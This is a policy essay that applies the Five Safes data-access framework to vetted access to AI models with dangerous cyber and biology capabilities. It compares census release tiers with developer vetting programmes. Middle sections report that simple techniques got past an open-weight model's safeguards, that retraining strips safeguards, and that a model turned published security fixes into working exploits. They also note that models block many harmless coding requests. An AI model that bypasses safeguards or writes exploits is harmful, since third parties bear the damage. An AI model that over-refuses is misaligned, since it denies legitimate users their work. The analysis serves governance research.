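# The Five Safes framework applied to access to dangerous AI capabilities

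## What the Five Safes are and how access to dangerous AI capabilities is restricted

The Five Safes is a framework for deciding who may use sensitive data, and on what terms. It divides the decision into five linked questions about the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs. Statistical offices, tax departments and health data services use it when researchers ask to analyse microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms rather than totals and averages. The framework began in the United Kingdom and has spread to countries including Australia, Mexico and Norway. Green and Ritchie (2023) call it the default framework for governing confidential data in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*.

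Developers of AI models now face a similar decision. Some of their models can help an attacker break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon, and the same abilities are useful to people who defend those systems or study disease. Developers currently block such uses for the general public and lift some of these blocks for users they have vetted. Whether the questions that data services ask about records can also organise decisions about models depends first on what those questions mean for data access.

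### Origin and wording

Felix Ritchie devised the framework at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) in the winter of 2002/2003. The office held detailed survey returns from British businesses, which academics had been interested in since the late 1990s. The usual way to make confidential data available was to remove details until nobody could recognise anyone in it, but this rarely worked for business data. Ritchie (2008) explained in *Secure access to confidential microdata* that anonymising business records tends to destroy the information researchers want.

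ONS therefore planned a secure facility, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, where researchers would work on the real records over a network but could not take them away. They had no email or internet access inside it, and only laboratory staff could release results. The ONS board received the security model with the proposal for the laboratory in early 2003, before the computers were in place. A pilot with ten academic users opened in January 2004.

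That first model had four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs. Ritchie's colleagues at ONS called it the "VML security model", after the laboratory. "Safe data" was added in 2007 so that the model could also describe files the office had already partly or wholly anonymised. The present name arose more or less by accident. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes* (2016), trace it to a Google search made in New Zealand in 2013.

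The five questions, in the wording of Ritchie, in *The 'Five Safes'* (2017), are these:

| Element | Question | What the custodian considers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Law, ethics, purpose and public benefit |
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted to use it in an appropriate manner? | Skills, training, incentives to follow the rules |
| Safe settings | Does the access facility limit unauthorised use? | Storage, computer security, supervision |
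| Safe data | Is there a disclosure risk in the data itself? | How much detail the records contain |
| Safe outputs | Are the statistical results non-disclosive? | Whether a published table or figure could expose somebody |

The custodian, here the statistical office, is the body that holds the asset and decides on access. "Non-disclosive" means the results reveal nothing about an identifiable individual. *The Five Safes*, the framework's website, now gives slightly fuller versions of some questions: whether a project is lawful, ethical and sensible as well as appropriate, and whether the facility limits mistakes as well as unauthorised use.

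Ritchie calls the controls on projects, people and settings managerial, and those on data and outputs statistical. The statistical controls draw on statistical disclosure control, which comprises methods for judging and reducing the chance that data or results reveal facts about a person. For decades these methods dominated the academic literature and the law, which focused on whether data were "identifiable". A main aim of the Five Safes was to give training, contracts and secure rooms the same weight as these methods.

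The framework has no rule for how much risk to accept. Desai and colleagues concede that one could say it "solves no problem", since it only structures a discussion. Their account of its value relies on their own experience of using it, and Ritchie is an author of most of the works that define it, so the claims for its success come largely from people with a stake in it. There is better evidence that it is widely used. Green and Ritchie list the research data centres of ONS, the UK tax authority, the Scottish health service's safe havens and the national statistical offices of Canada and New Zealand among those that describe themselves in its terms.

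### How the five questions fit together

Ritchie meant "safe" as a scale. Desai and colleagues write that safety "is a measure, not a state". For safe data, the question is how easily someone could identify a person in the file, and the answer may be "very easily". A custodian can grade each element with a statistical model of risk or simply on a range from very low to very high, as long as it can tell more safe from less safe. According to Green and Ritchie, however, organisations began in the early 2010s to read the name as a demand that every element be safe in the ordinary sense, and to treat any setting short of that as a hazard.

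The older way of thinking persists. Desai and colleagues recall a data owner who rejected a paper called "Safe use, not safe data" because data must always be safe. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", which they call meaningless. That seems right, since the framework sets no level to comply with.

The use as a whole has to be safe, and a custodian establishes this by considering the elements separately and then together. Desai and colleagues illustrate the separate stage with an example in which an office asks whether researchers should have access to a certain dataset for epidemiology, and someone replies that it depends on the facility. These are separate questions, because the ethical case for the research does not change with the computer system. The office should decide whether the purpose is acceptable on the assumption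 that a suitable facility, suitable users and suitable training can all exist. If no secure facility turns out to be available, the proposal fails on settings, but the judgement about the purpose stands. Lawyers, statisticians and engineers can therefore each work on their own part without waiting for the others.

The security comes from the joint stage, where the custodian checks the assumptions against each other, such as whether the training that the lawyers assumed suits the system that the engineers built. One control can be weak or missing if others make up for it, because only their combined effect counts. Ed Humpherson, Director General at the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, reports that practitioners like to compare the five to a graphic equaliser, whose sliders a listener adjusts until the whole sounds right. The people who run ONS's Integrated Data Service made the same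 point to him, saying that the five are not separate minimum standards.

A Five Safes description should include missing controls. For example, anyone may download an open file for any purpose, including a malicious one. In the 2017 paper, Ritchie advises the custodian to record that use of the file is uncontrolled, rather than call "safe projects" irrelevant. The two descriptions have the same practical effect, but the first shows where the custodian has accepted a limit on what it can do.

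Controls can also overlap. In the original laboratory, controls on projects, people and settings guarded against deliberate misuse, while those on settings and outputs guarded against accidents. Ritchie wanted overlapping controls for every risk that ONS had identified, since no single measure could guarantee security at a reasonable cost. Combining controls allows a custodian to relax one because another is strong, and it provides a second barrier if the first fails. But a custodian who relaxes a control too much loses the benefit of that second barrier.

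Many practitioners treat the level of detail in the data as the residual among the five, meaning that the custodian settles it last, once it knows who will use the data, for what and where. Desai and colleagues argue that training courses, application forms and secure servers take money and time from researchers and custodians but still allow the research to happen, while removing detail from the records prevents some research. A custodian should therefore remove only the detail that the other controls cannot protect.

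Ritchie derives this reasoning from an approach that treats access as the custodian's objective and confidentiality as a constraint on it. Someone who started with protection as the objective would have much less reason to leave the data until last. Even Green and Ritchie, who support this order, describe it as a suggestion. They note that the detail in a dataset is sometimes fixed in advance, so the other controls must adjust to it. The ONS laboratory was close to such a case, because its planners always assumed that the data were unsafe and relied on the other controls for protection.

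### One census, three forms of release

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) applies different access controls to several samples of individual records from the 2021 census of England and Wales, as described in its 2023 user guide. One sample is a public file, and another, which ONS calls "safeguarded", can be downloaded under licence. The most detailed is available only in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved researchers analyse the records without taking them away.

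| | Public file | Licensed download | Trusted research environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1% of people | 5% of people | 10% of people |
| Variables | 19 | 89 | 189 |
| Smallest area shown | Region | Region | Local authority |
| Projects | Any purpose | Statistical research, on licence terms | Accredited projects |
| People | Anyone | Registered users who sign a licence | Accredited researchers with current training |
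| Setting | Anywhere | The researcher's own computer | Controlled environment |
| Outputs | No check | No check | Staff check everything before release |

ONS intends the public file, which contains 604,351 records, for teaching, including geography lessons for sixteen-year-olds. ONS cannot know who downloads it, so nearly all the protection has to come from how the file is prepared. ONS removed names, addresses and dates of birth from all the samples and swapped some details between records. For the public file, it also kept the sample small and the categories broad. The licence forbids attempts to identify anyone, but nobody can monitor whether users comply. These protections make the file less useful, and ONS warns that it may not suit serious analysis.

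With the licensed download, ONS knows who the users are and has their signatures, but it cannot see their computers. According to *Using the Five Safes*, a guide on the framework's website, the usual reasoning about such files is that researchers are sometimes careless or forgetful, so the data owner has to assume that things will go wrong and build a good deal of protection into the data, though less than an open file needs.

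When ONS adds detail that could make people easier to identify, it reduces detail elsewhere. A second version of the licensed sample names smaller areas, each with at least 120,000 inhabitants, but has 87 variables instead of 89 and somewhat broader categories. A third version covers whole households. Because a family is easier to recognise than a single person, ONS limited that sample to 1% of households and 56 variables, left out households of more than eight people, and replaced each member's ethnic group with an indication of whether the household shares one.

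The sample in the trusted research environment has ten times as many variables as the public file and goes down to individual local authorities. The office says it protects this sample mainly through the way researchers access it. Researchers and their projects must be accredited, training must be up to date, and the records stay inside the system. Before any result leaves, staff check that it reveals nothing about an individual, a step known as output checking. The 2023 guide placed this sample in the Integrated Data Service; Office for National Statistics' *Census 2021 Individual Secure Microdata Sample* (2025) is an entry in the catalogue of another ONS facility, the Secure Research Service.

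The three forms also differ in who pays and when. Desai and colleagues point out that an open file takes a large investment at the start and then costs almost nothing for each additional user. A secure facility costs money for as long as it runs, and manual output checking costs more with every result a researcher wants to take out. An open file is therefore attractive when there are many users with simple needs.

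Each of the three files is acceptable under its own controls, and swapping those controls would be a mistake. If ONS put the 189-variable sample on its website, it would expose people. If it required accreditation from every schoolteacher who wanted the 19-variable file, it would waste everyone's time and protect nobody.

### Dangerous capabilities, uplift and gated access

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help a user cause severe harm. The main fields of concern are cyberattacks and biology. For cyberattacks, a model might read the code of a widely used program, find a flaw its makers do not know about, and write software that uses the flaw to take over other people's machines. In biology, a model might guide someone with little laboratory experience through producing a dangerous pathogen and work out why an attempt failed.

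Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the alternatives available to them, such as search engines, textbooks, colleagues or a different model. It depends on the user and the alternatives as well as the model, so no single figure can capture a model's uplift. For example, a trained virologist may gain little from an explanation that would keep a beginner from giving up. Uplift also shrinks when a comparable open-weight model exists, because anyone can download its trained parameters (weights) and run it beyond the developer's control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models in November 2025.

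The same update reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. This was a precaution and does not show that the models would provide such help. Cyber security poses a different problem, because developers cannot simply train away dangerous skills that are also useful. Writing code is among the most valuable things a model can do, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the same skill could serve offensive operations. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) notes that the ability that lets a security team find and repair a flaw would also help an intruder exploit it.

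Developers have settled for now on baseline safeguards for all users and a separate route for defenders, an arrangement that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) set out in February. Anthropic states that its generally available models block most cyber work, and that it is still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests they block. When OpenAI demonstrated its default GPT-5.5 model with a request to write an attack on a published software flaw, the system either flagged the conversation and pointed the user to the vetted programme, or declined and offered a defensive tool. Developers train models to refuse such requests and add safeguard classifiers, which are programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and block or flag those they classify as harmful. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, on a biological test of requests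 for help in evading screening, every version with full production safeguards refused. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused until OpenAI supplied a corrected version.

The other part is gated access, which gives only vetted users a more capable model, or the same model with fewer blocks. In biology, OpenAI has a separate model for life-science research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), only qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners could use it, and an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) reports that it became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September. In cyber security, developers more often adjust the blocks. Anthropic varies the safeguards on its models across three tiers of vetted users, all of whom remain bound by its ordinary usage policy. As recently as June 2026,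 Anthropic was withholding a stronger model from general release because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber skills. OpenAI had by then moved further towards vetting. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as concentrating less on what its models can do and more on who gets to use them, with plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

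## The argument for using the framework on AI capabilities, and its weak premises

Once a developer vets users for a restricted model, it has to settle who they are, what they want to do and what they may take away, much as a statistical office does. The Five Safes therefore looks like a ready-made guide, but nobody appears to have published a full case for using it on dangerous capabilities. Green and Ritchie cite a 2022 review by Jefferson and colleagues, which concluded that the existing five categories can handle AI models. The technical controls they mention from that review concern the disclosure of data, however, and not what a model enables its user to do. A case for dangerous capabilities would need these premises:

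1. The asset is valuable, and nobody can make it harmless without losing much of its use.
2. The risk of giving access depends on several controls acting together.
3. The five questions cover the controls that matter.
4. The custodian is the only practical source of the asset.
5. The risk that remains after the controls is tolerable.

If all five claims hold, the custodian should grant access and use the five questions to set the terms. The claims about value and joint control apply fairly well to models. The claim that the custodian is the only source is already false for much of cyber security, and the claim about tolerable risk must hold even in a worst case that data services do not face.

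### Value and hazard in one asset

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A developer that judges only the text of the request will turn away some researchers or help some attackers, wherever it draws the line. Attackers can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Wybitul concludes that the developer needs evidence about the user that is hard to fake, such as a verified job at a research institute.

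The premise is sound for the version of a model that specialists need, because removing knowledge of viral surface proteins, even cleanly, would leave virologists without the tool. It is weaker for the version that everyone else uses, because most people never ask about these proteins and would probably not miss the knowledge. ONS could similarly strip detail from a census file meant for classrooms without much loss. However, Wybitul doubts that developers can remove knowledge cleanly. Methods for removing it from a trained model, known as unlearning, often hide it instead, and a capability is hard to define or to cut out without side effects. The premise is stronger in cyber security, because the risky skill is so close to ordinary programming.

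### Exposure and uplift

Data services and AI developers try to prevent different harms. A data service protects third parties, the people in its records, from exposure. A researcher who studies how wages vary with education doesn't need to know what any particular person earns, so the service can release the finding and withhold the identities. An AI developer has to stop the user from gaining an ability, which may be the very ability an honest user needs. For example, a security tester who wants to prove that a flaw is serious needs a working exploit (software that uses the flaw to break in), as does a criminal.

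Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that a custodian of medical records can reveal some facts and keep others private, but can't divide know-how this way. There is no point at which users know enough to do good but too little to do harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text, without the last piece of code needed to generate any text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it.

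The difference also matters when access ends. A researcher whose account is closed by a data service keeps only the results that staff have checked. When a developer closes an account, the user still has the code and laboratory instructions the model produced, as well as whatever they learned from using it. There are exceptions, since a researcher who recognised a neighbour in the records will still remember it, and a novice who relied on the model at every step loses much of the ability along with the account. But an exploit keeps working until someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix. A developer therefore gets less protection from revoking access than a data service does, and has more reason to check people and purposes beforehand.

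The worst misuse of an AI model could do harm on a far larger scale than the worst misuse of a dataset. If someone copied the most detailed 2021 census sample, which holds about six million records, and identified most of the people in it, those people would permanently lose control of private details, and ONS might struggle to get honest answers to the next census. The harm would still fall mainly on the people in the file. With a model, the number of victims doesn't depend on anything the developer holds. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber operations, describes future systems that could conduct entire cyberattacks at machine speed without human involvement, for example in support of an invasion. One user who made a contagious pathogen with a model's help could start an epidemic.

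### Joint controls and the gaps between the questions

It is easy to accept that the risk from a model depends on several controls together. The same weights pose a different risk behind a monitored chat service than as a download that anyone can retrain. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) starts from the premise that a model's impact depends on both the kind of access and who receives it.

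Controls on AI can fail together. Even for data, Green and Ritchie criticise simple trade-offs between controls, because how well a system protects records depends partly on how well its users are trained. Gated access can make this dependence worse. A developer relaxes its output blocks for users it has vetted, so a thief who takes over a vetted account gets past both the vetting and the blocks in one step. Publishing the weights goes further and ends the developer's control over settings and outputs at once. Vetting the first recipients cannot make up for that if they pass on copies. These are good reasons to judge the controls jointly, as the premise requires, and to keep a second barrier in place.

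Apart from the wider complaint that the Five Safes is a box-ticking exercise, its five questions may not cover everything that matters. Shevlane describes controls on use in terms of who, what, when, where, why and how. Most of these fit the framework. "People" covers who, "projects" covers why, and "settings" covers where and how. "Data" would have to mean the capabilities in the model, and "outputs" what it may produce for the user. "When" has no obvious place, but timing matters because a capability that only one company had in April may be freely available by August.

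The Australian Computer Society has proposed extra categories for data access, including "safe lifecycle" for changes over time and "safe response" for accidents. Green and Ritchie reply that the existing framework can accommodate these concerns and that more categories would blur the distinctions between categories. This is reasonable, but a developer would have to remember to write review dates and incident plans into its decisions, because the five headings don't mention either.

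None of the questions covers the custodian's own motives, either. A statistical office gains little from admitting one more researcher, but an AI company may gain paying customers from looser access even when, as Kembery and Reed point out, the same access helps malicious users. The framework also doesn't settle how to classify agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions over many steps. Green and Ritchie describe a debate over whether an AI system belongs under people, settings or outputs, and they welcome it because it forces custodians to examine their assumptions. But a developer deciding whether an agent may access a live network needs an answer to that question.

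### Open-weight models and the custodian's position

Only ONS holds the census returns for England and Wales, so a researcher it refuses cannot get the same records elsewhere. A frontier AI developer can also be the only holder of a capability for a while. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Just Security counted 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations.

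Anthropic's lead over open models lasted about four months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws. It outscored both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also restricted access at first, but only for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then released the weights.

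Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 for the restricted model, Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so its assessment warrants some caution. But even effective safeguards would offer limited protection, since anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to drop them.

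Measurements of the lag between open and closed models roughly agree with this episode. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), the latest cyber estimate from the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as a comparison between today's best open model and the closed models of six to seven months ago. If those months are counted back from October, the gap was closer to four or five months when GLM-5.3 came out. The shorter figure matters more to a custodian, because defenders lose their exclusive lead on the day the weights are released.

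Government testers got similar results for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on individual cyber tasks and almost seven on a simulated attack through a corporate network. It gave the network result less weight because it had fewer such simulations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February.

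General ability may spread faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model 93 days behind the public frontier on 3 December, but only 64 days behind a month earlier, when its weights came out. These figures compare public releases. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models in house, because they tend to take months to release a model and Z.ai probably takes days. That lead helps defenders only if the companies let them use the unreleased models.

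The evidence for biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. These scores do not show how far a beginner would get in a laboratory with the model's help.

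A cautious developer cannot restore its exclusive position on its own. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had meanwhile published an open model with higher general scores. Those scores did not measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests, but the example illustrates how little one company's caution restrains another. The premise that the custodian is the only practical source therefore holds only for a limited time, which in cyber security has recently been less than a year.

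### What a gate is worth if it only buys time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. During that time, a gate can postpone attacks and let defenders make repairs that outlast the gate. Defenders can make many lasting repairs in cyber security, because attackers cannot use a flaw on machines that already have the fix. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

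However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes some security fixes before it ships them. The model used the published fixes to identify the flaws and built attacks on six recent releases, at a computing cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. A burst of fixes from a gated model can therefore give attackers new leads if software makers are slow to ship those fixes. The value of restricting access depends on how many fixes defenders can get to users before a comparable open model arrives.

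Closed models will keep their lead over open models as long as they keep improving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which measured cyber tasks by how long they take people. The length of task that the best models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months. These figures imply that an attacker with the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as those a defender can handle with the best closed model. This advantage is useful only to defenders who are given access to the closed model.

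Many defenders do not get access, and critics of gating concentrate on them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that attackers can now run near-frontier agents out of sight while defenders are denied Mythos. SecureWorld's *Alert* attributes a related argument to Niels Provos, a security researcher, and Saif Khan, a former architect of export-control policy. They argue that restricting American models without a plan for open alternatives handicaps American defenders and does not slow the spread of the capability. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar argument, that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

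Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the argument further than the evidence allows. Restricting access to the closed model still withholds any capabilities that the open one lacks. The complaint that restrictions exclude defenders is a better argument for admitting more of them, and sooner, than for removing the restrictions. The delay may also matter less than its supporters think. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But that is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran privately.

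A delay probably helps less in biology, because a population can't be given the equivalent of a software update, and vaccines and disease surveillance can take much longer than six months to put in place. Governments could use a short delay for quicker measures, such as having DNA manufacturers screen their orders. Otherwise, restricting access mostly postpones the harm, though postponing an epidemic still has some value.

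### How much remaining risk is tolerable

Data services accept some risk because refusing all access would prevent research. A developer can make the same argument about models, since a defender without access may leave a flaw unfixed. Green and Ritchie argue that data custodians need not put a number on the remaining risk. They point out that even the most precise calculations of disclosure risk rest on assumptions about an attacker's motives, time and outside information. They would rather have decision-makers weigh the evidence openly and build agreement.

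That is sensible where mistakes are survivable and custodians can learn from them. With rare catastrophes, custodians can learn little until it is too late, and admitting more users makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a developer admits 5,000 people, and each independently has one chance in 10,000 of using the model for a grave attack. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 39%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can be right about almost everyone it vets and still face a large overall risk. A custodian might tolerate a risk that large for a privacy breach but should not for a pandemic.

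Supporters of gated access can reply that only added risk counts, and that a gate's failure adds little when a comparable open model is available. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the case for having a gate, because the closer the open model is in capability, the less harm a working gate prevents. A gate would be most useful if a developer had a biological model far ahead of any open one, but its failure would then also do the most harm.

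AI developers largely decide for themselves what risk is tolerable, although the harm would fall on other people. For official data in Britain, by contrast, the Digital Economy Act 2017 created accreditation processes for projects, people, settings and outputs, which the UK Statistics Authority oversees.

### Other ways of organising access

Shevlane's term "structured access" covers arrangements in which people use a model, usually over the internet, without holding a copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer limits what users can do, either in the model itself or through procedures such as vetting, and prevents them from altering or reproducing the model to escape those limits. A trusted research environment has a similar design. The Five Safes covers a wider range of cases, including completely open downloads, but its five questions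 address how to stop copying only indirectly. Developers need guidance on this, and Shevlane gives more of it.

Know-your-customer rules require banks to check who their clients are, chiefly to prevent money laundering. Security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust someone with classified material, though access normally also requires a need to know. Both mainly address the framework's question about people. A bank may also ask what an account is for, and the need-to-know requirement resembles project approval, but neither procedure covers what a model should be able to do or what it may produce.

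Wybitul combines checks on people with checks on outputs. A classifier would first assign the model's answer to a risk category, such as advanced virology. The system would then compare the user's verified credentials with the requirements for that category. Everyday questions would need no verification, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. In borderline cases it would let the answer continue but keep a fuller log for review. The design exists only on paper. It also uses affiliation as a proxy for purpose, so a virologist with a genuine post who intended harm would pass.

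Kembery and Reed want companies to publish Responsible Access Policies. Each policy would centre on a grid of user groups, from governments to the general public, and kinds of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. For each combination, the company would judge whether the evidence supports access, counts against it or is still too weak to decide. It would also commit in advance to the conditions for granting and withdrawing access. CFG addresses a narrower decision, whether to publish a model's weights, and would allow more openness only as developers demonstrate that they can manage the risks.

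| Approach | Projects | People | Settings | Data (capabilities in the model) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane: structured access | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Kembery and Reed: access policies | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wybitul: credentials and risk categories | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CFG: tiered release of weights | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Know-your-customer rules | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
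| Security clearance with need to know | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |

Purpose gets the least attention in these proposals. Shevlane says developers should control what people use a model for, but does not set out how to approve an individual project. Under Kembery and Reed's grid, a company could let a trusted auditor retrain a model while the public gets only a chat window, without asking what that auditor plans to do.

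## Safe people: deciding who may use a dangerous capability

Most proposals for restricting AI models give more detail about who the users are than about what they plan to do. Yet a custodian that calls a person "safe" may mean at least four things: that it has identified them, that they are competent, that they have good intentions, or that someone can hold them to account afterwards. These qualities don't always go together. A spy with a genuine passport and a doctorate is identified and competent but lacks good intentions, while a well-meaning student may know too little to avoid a serious mistake.

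Data services care a great deal about competence because they have to plan for careless or forgetful researchers. A developer whose model can write exploits has to worry more about intent, which is the hardest of the four qualities to check.

### What accreditation, training and contracts establish

The UK's scheme for official data gives an idea of how much a custodian can find out in advance. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits individual researchers against published criteria. An applicant has to:

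1. hold a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or have at least three years' experience of quantitative research;
2. take a course called Safe Researcher Training and pass the test that follows it;
3. sign a declaration promising to protect the data;
4. agree to appear in a public register of accredited researchers.

Accreditation lasts five years. People without the degree or the experience can apply for provisional accreditation and work under a fully accredited colleague. A researcher who unlawfully discloses personal information from the records faces up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

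These steps establish competence fairly well. The course and the declaration also make it hard for a researcher to claim ignorance later, and the register lets outsiders see who has access. But an applicant who secretly wanted to look up a former partner could complete every step.

Data services often want the researcher's employer to sign too. A university that could lose access for all its researchers has a reason to supervise each of them. Sanctions also deter misuse, but only by people whom the custodian can identify and the courts can reach.

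| Measure | Identified | Competent | Well-intentioned | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Yes | Yes, in research | No | Partly, through the register |
| Training | No | Yes, in handling data | Slightly, by explaining why the rules matter | Partly |
| Institutional contract | Yes, the employer vouches | Partly | No | Yes |
| Sanctions | No | No | No, though they deter | Yes, within the courts' reach |

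The weak evidence about intent matters less for data than for dangerous AI capabilities. An academic has little to gain from identifying strangers in a census file and could lose a career by trying. But a working exploit is worth money to criminals, and somebody who wants to start an epidemic may not care about prison.

### How AI developers vet applicants

Anthropic and OpenAI both run several grades of access, and they exclude more people as the capability becomes more dangerous.

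| Programme | Who may apply | Who may not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Users of the free plan |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations with their own testers | Individuals |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | Individuals, and operators without such a testing role |
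| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue (cyber) | Organisations, and adults on paid plans | Anyone under 18 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red (cyber) | Organisations | Individuals |
| OpenAI, biology research access | Organisations | Independent scientists |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind (biology) | Organisations with business agreements, and US university laboratories | Independent scientists, and foreign universities without such an agreement |

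Anthropic created its tiers in October 2026, when it merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security teams. The tiers differ mainly in the type of work they cover. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what each applicant must provide. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which leaves little time to investigate an applicant's past.

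Anthropic asks for much more before granting Red Team Access, which covers authorised tests that imitate real attackers. An established testing firm needs a credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs to have been registered for at least a year, to employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and to supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can verify at the source and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A firm may give access to at most 75 people, all from the team named in its application.

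This is good evidence that the firm is real and its testers are skilled, but weaker evidence of what an individual tester intends. Background checks bear most directly on intent, but Anthropic only requires the firm to attest that it carries them out.

OpenAI also checks identity, and it requires individuals in its Daybreak programme to use a physical security key. An identity check at sign-up can't show who uses the account later, as borrowed accounts at UK Biobank illustrate. A key makes it much harder for a thief to get in with a stolen password, but the owner can still lend the key to someone. Organisations that want Daybreak Red go through stronger verification, and they need another approval for the specialised model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced in November. OpenAI states that no purchase or contract guarantees admission.

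OpenAI relies heavily on contracts for accountability. It holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their approved login details and forbids them to share those details. If someone breaks the terms and a third party sues, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. This gives a bank a strong reason to watch its staff, but it would do little to deter a person with no assets or someone working for a foreign government. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, and presents them as one layer alongside its other safeguards.

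In biology, OpenAI places more of the burden on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and to have a purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must declare that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the more capable GPT-Rosalind, adds that the research should have a clear public benefit and that only people with a defined, approved need should have access.

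These conditions come closest to the institutional contracts that data services use, and they probably guard against harmful intent better than an identity check can. Colleagues in a laboratory are more likely than a software company to notice that someone has started asking odd questions. But the arrangement depends on how well each institution supervises its people, and an institution that wants the model has an incentive to overstate its controls.

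None of these programmes lists a course on safe use as a requirement. Training would do little to stop deliberate misuse, but it could prevent some accidents, particularly when a vetted person hands the work to an agent. It would also be easy to copy from the data services.

### Matching credentials to the answer

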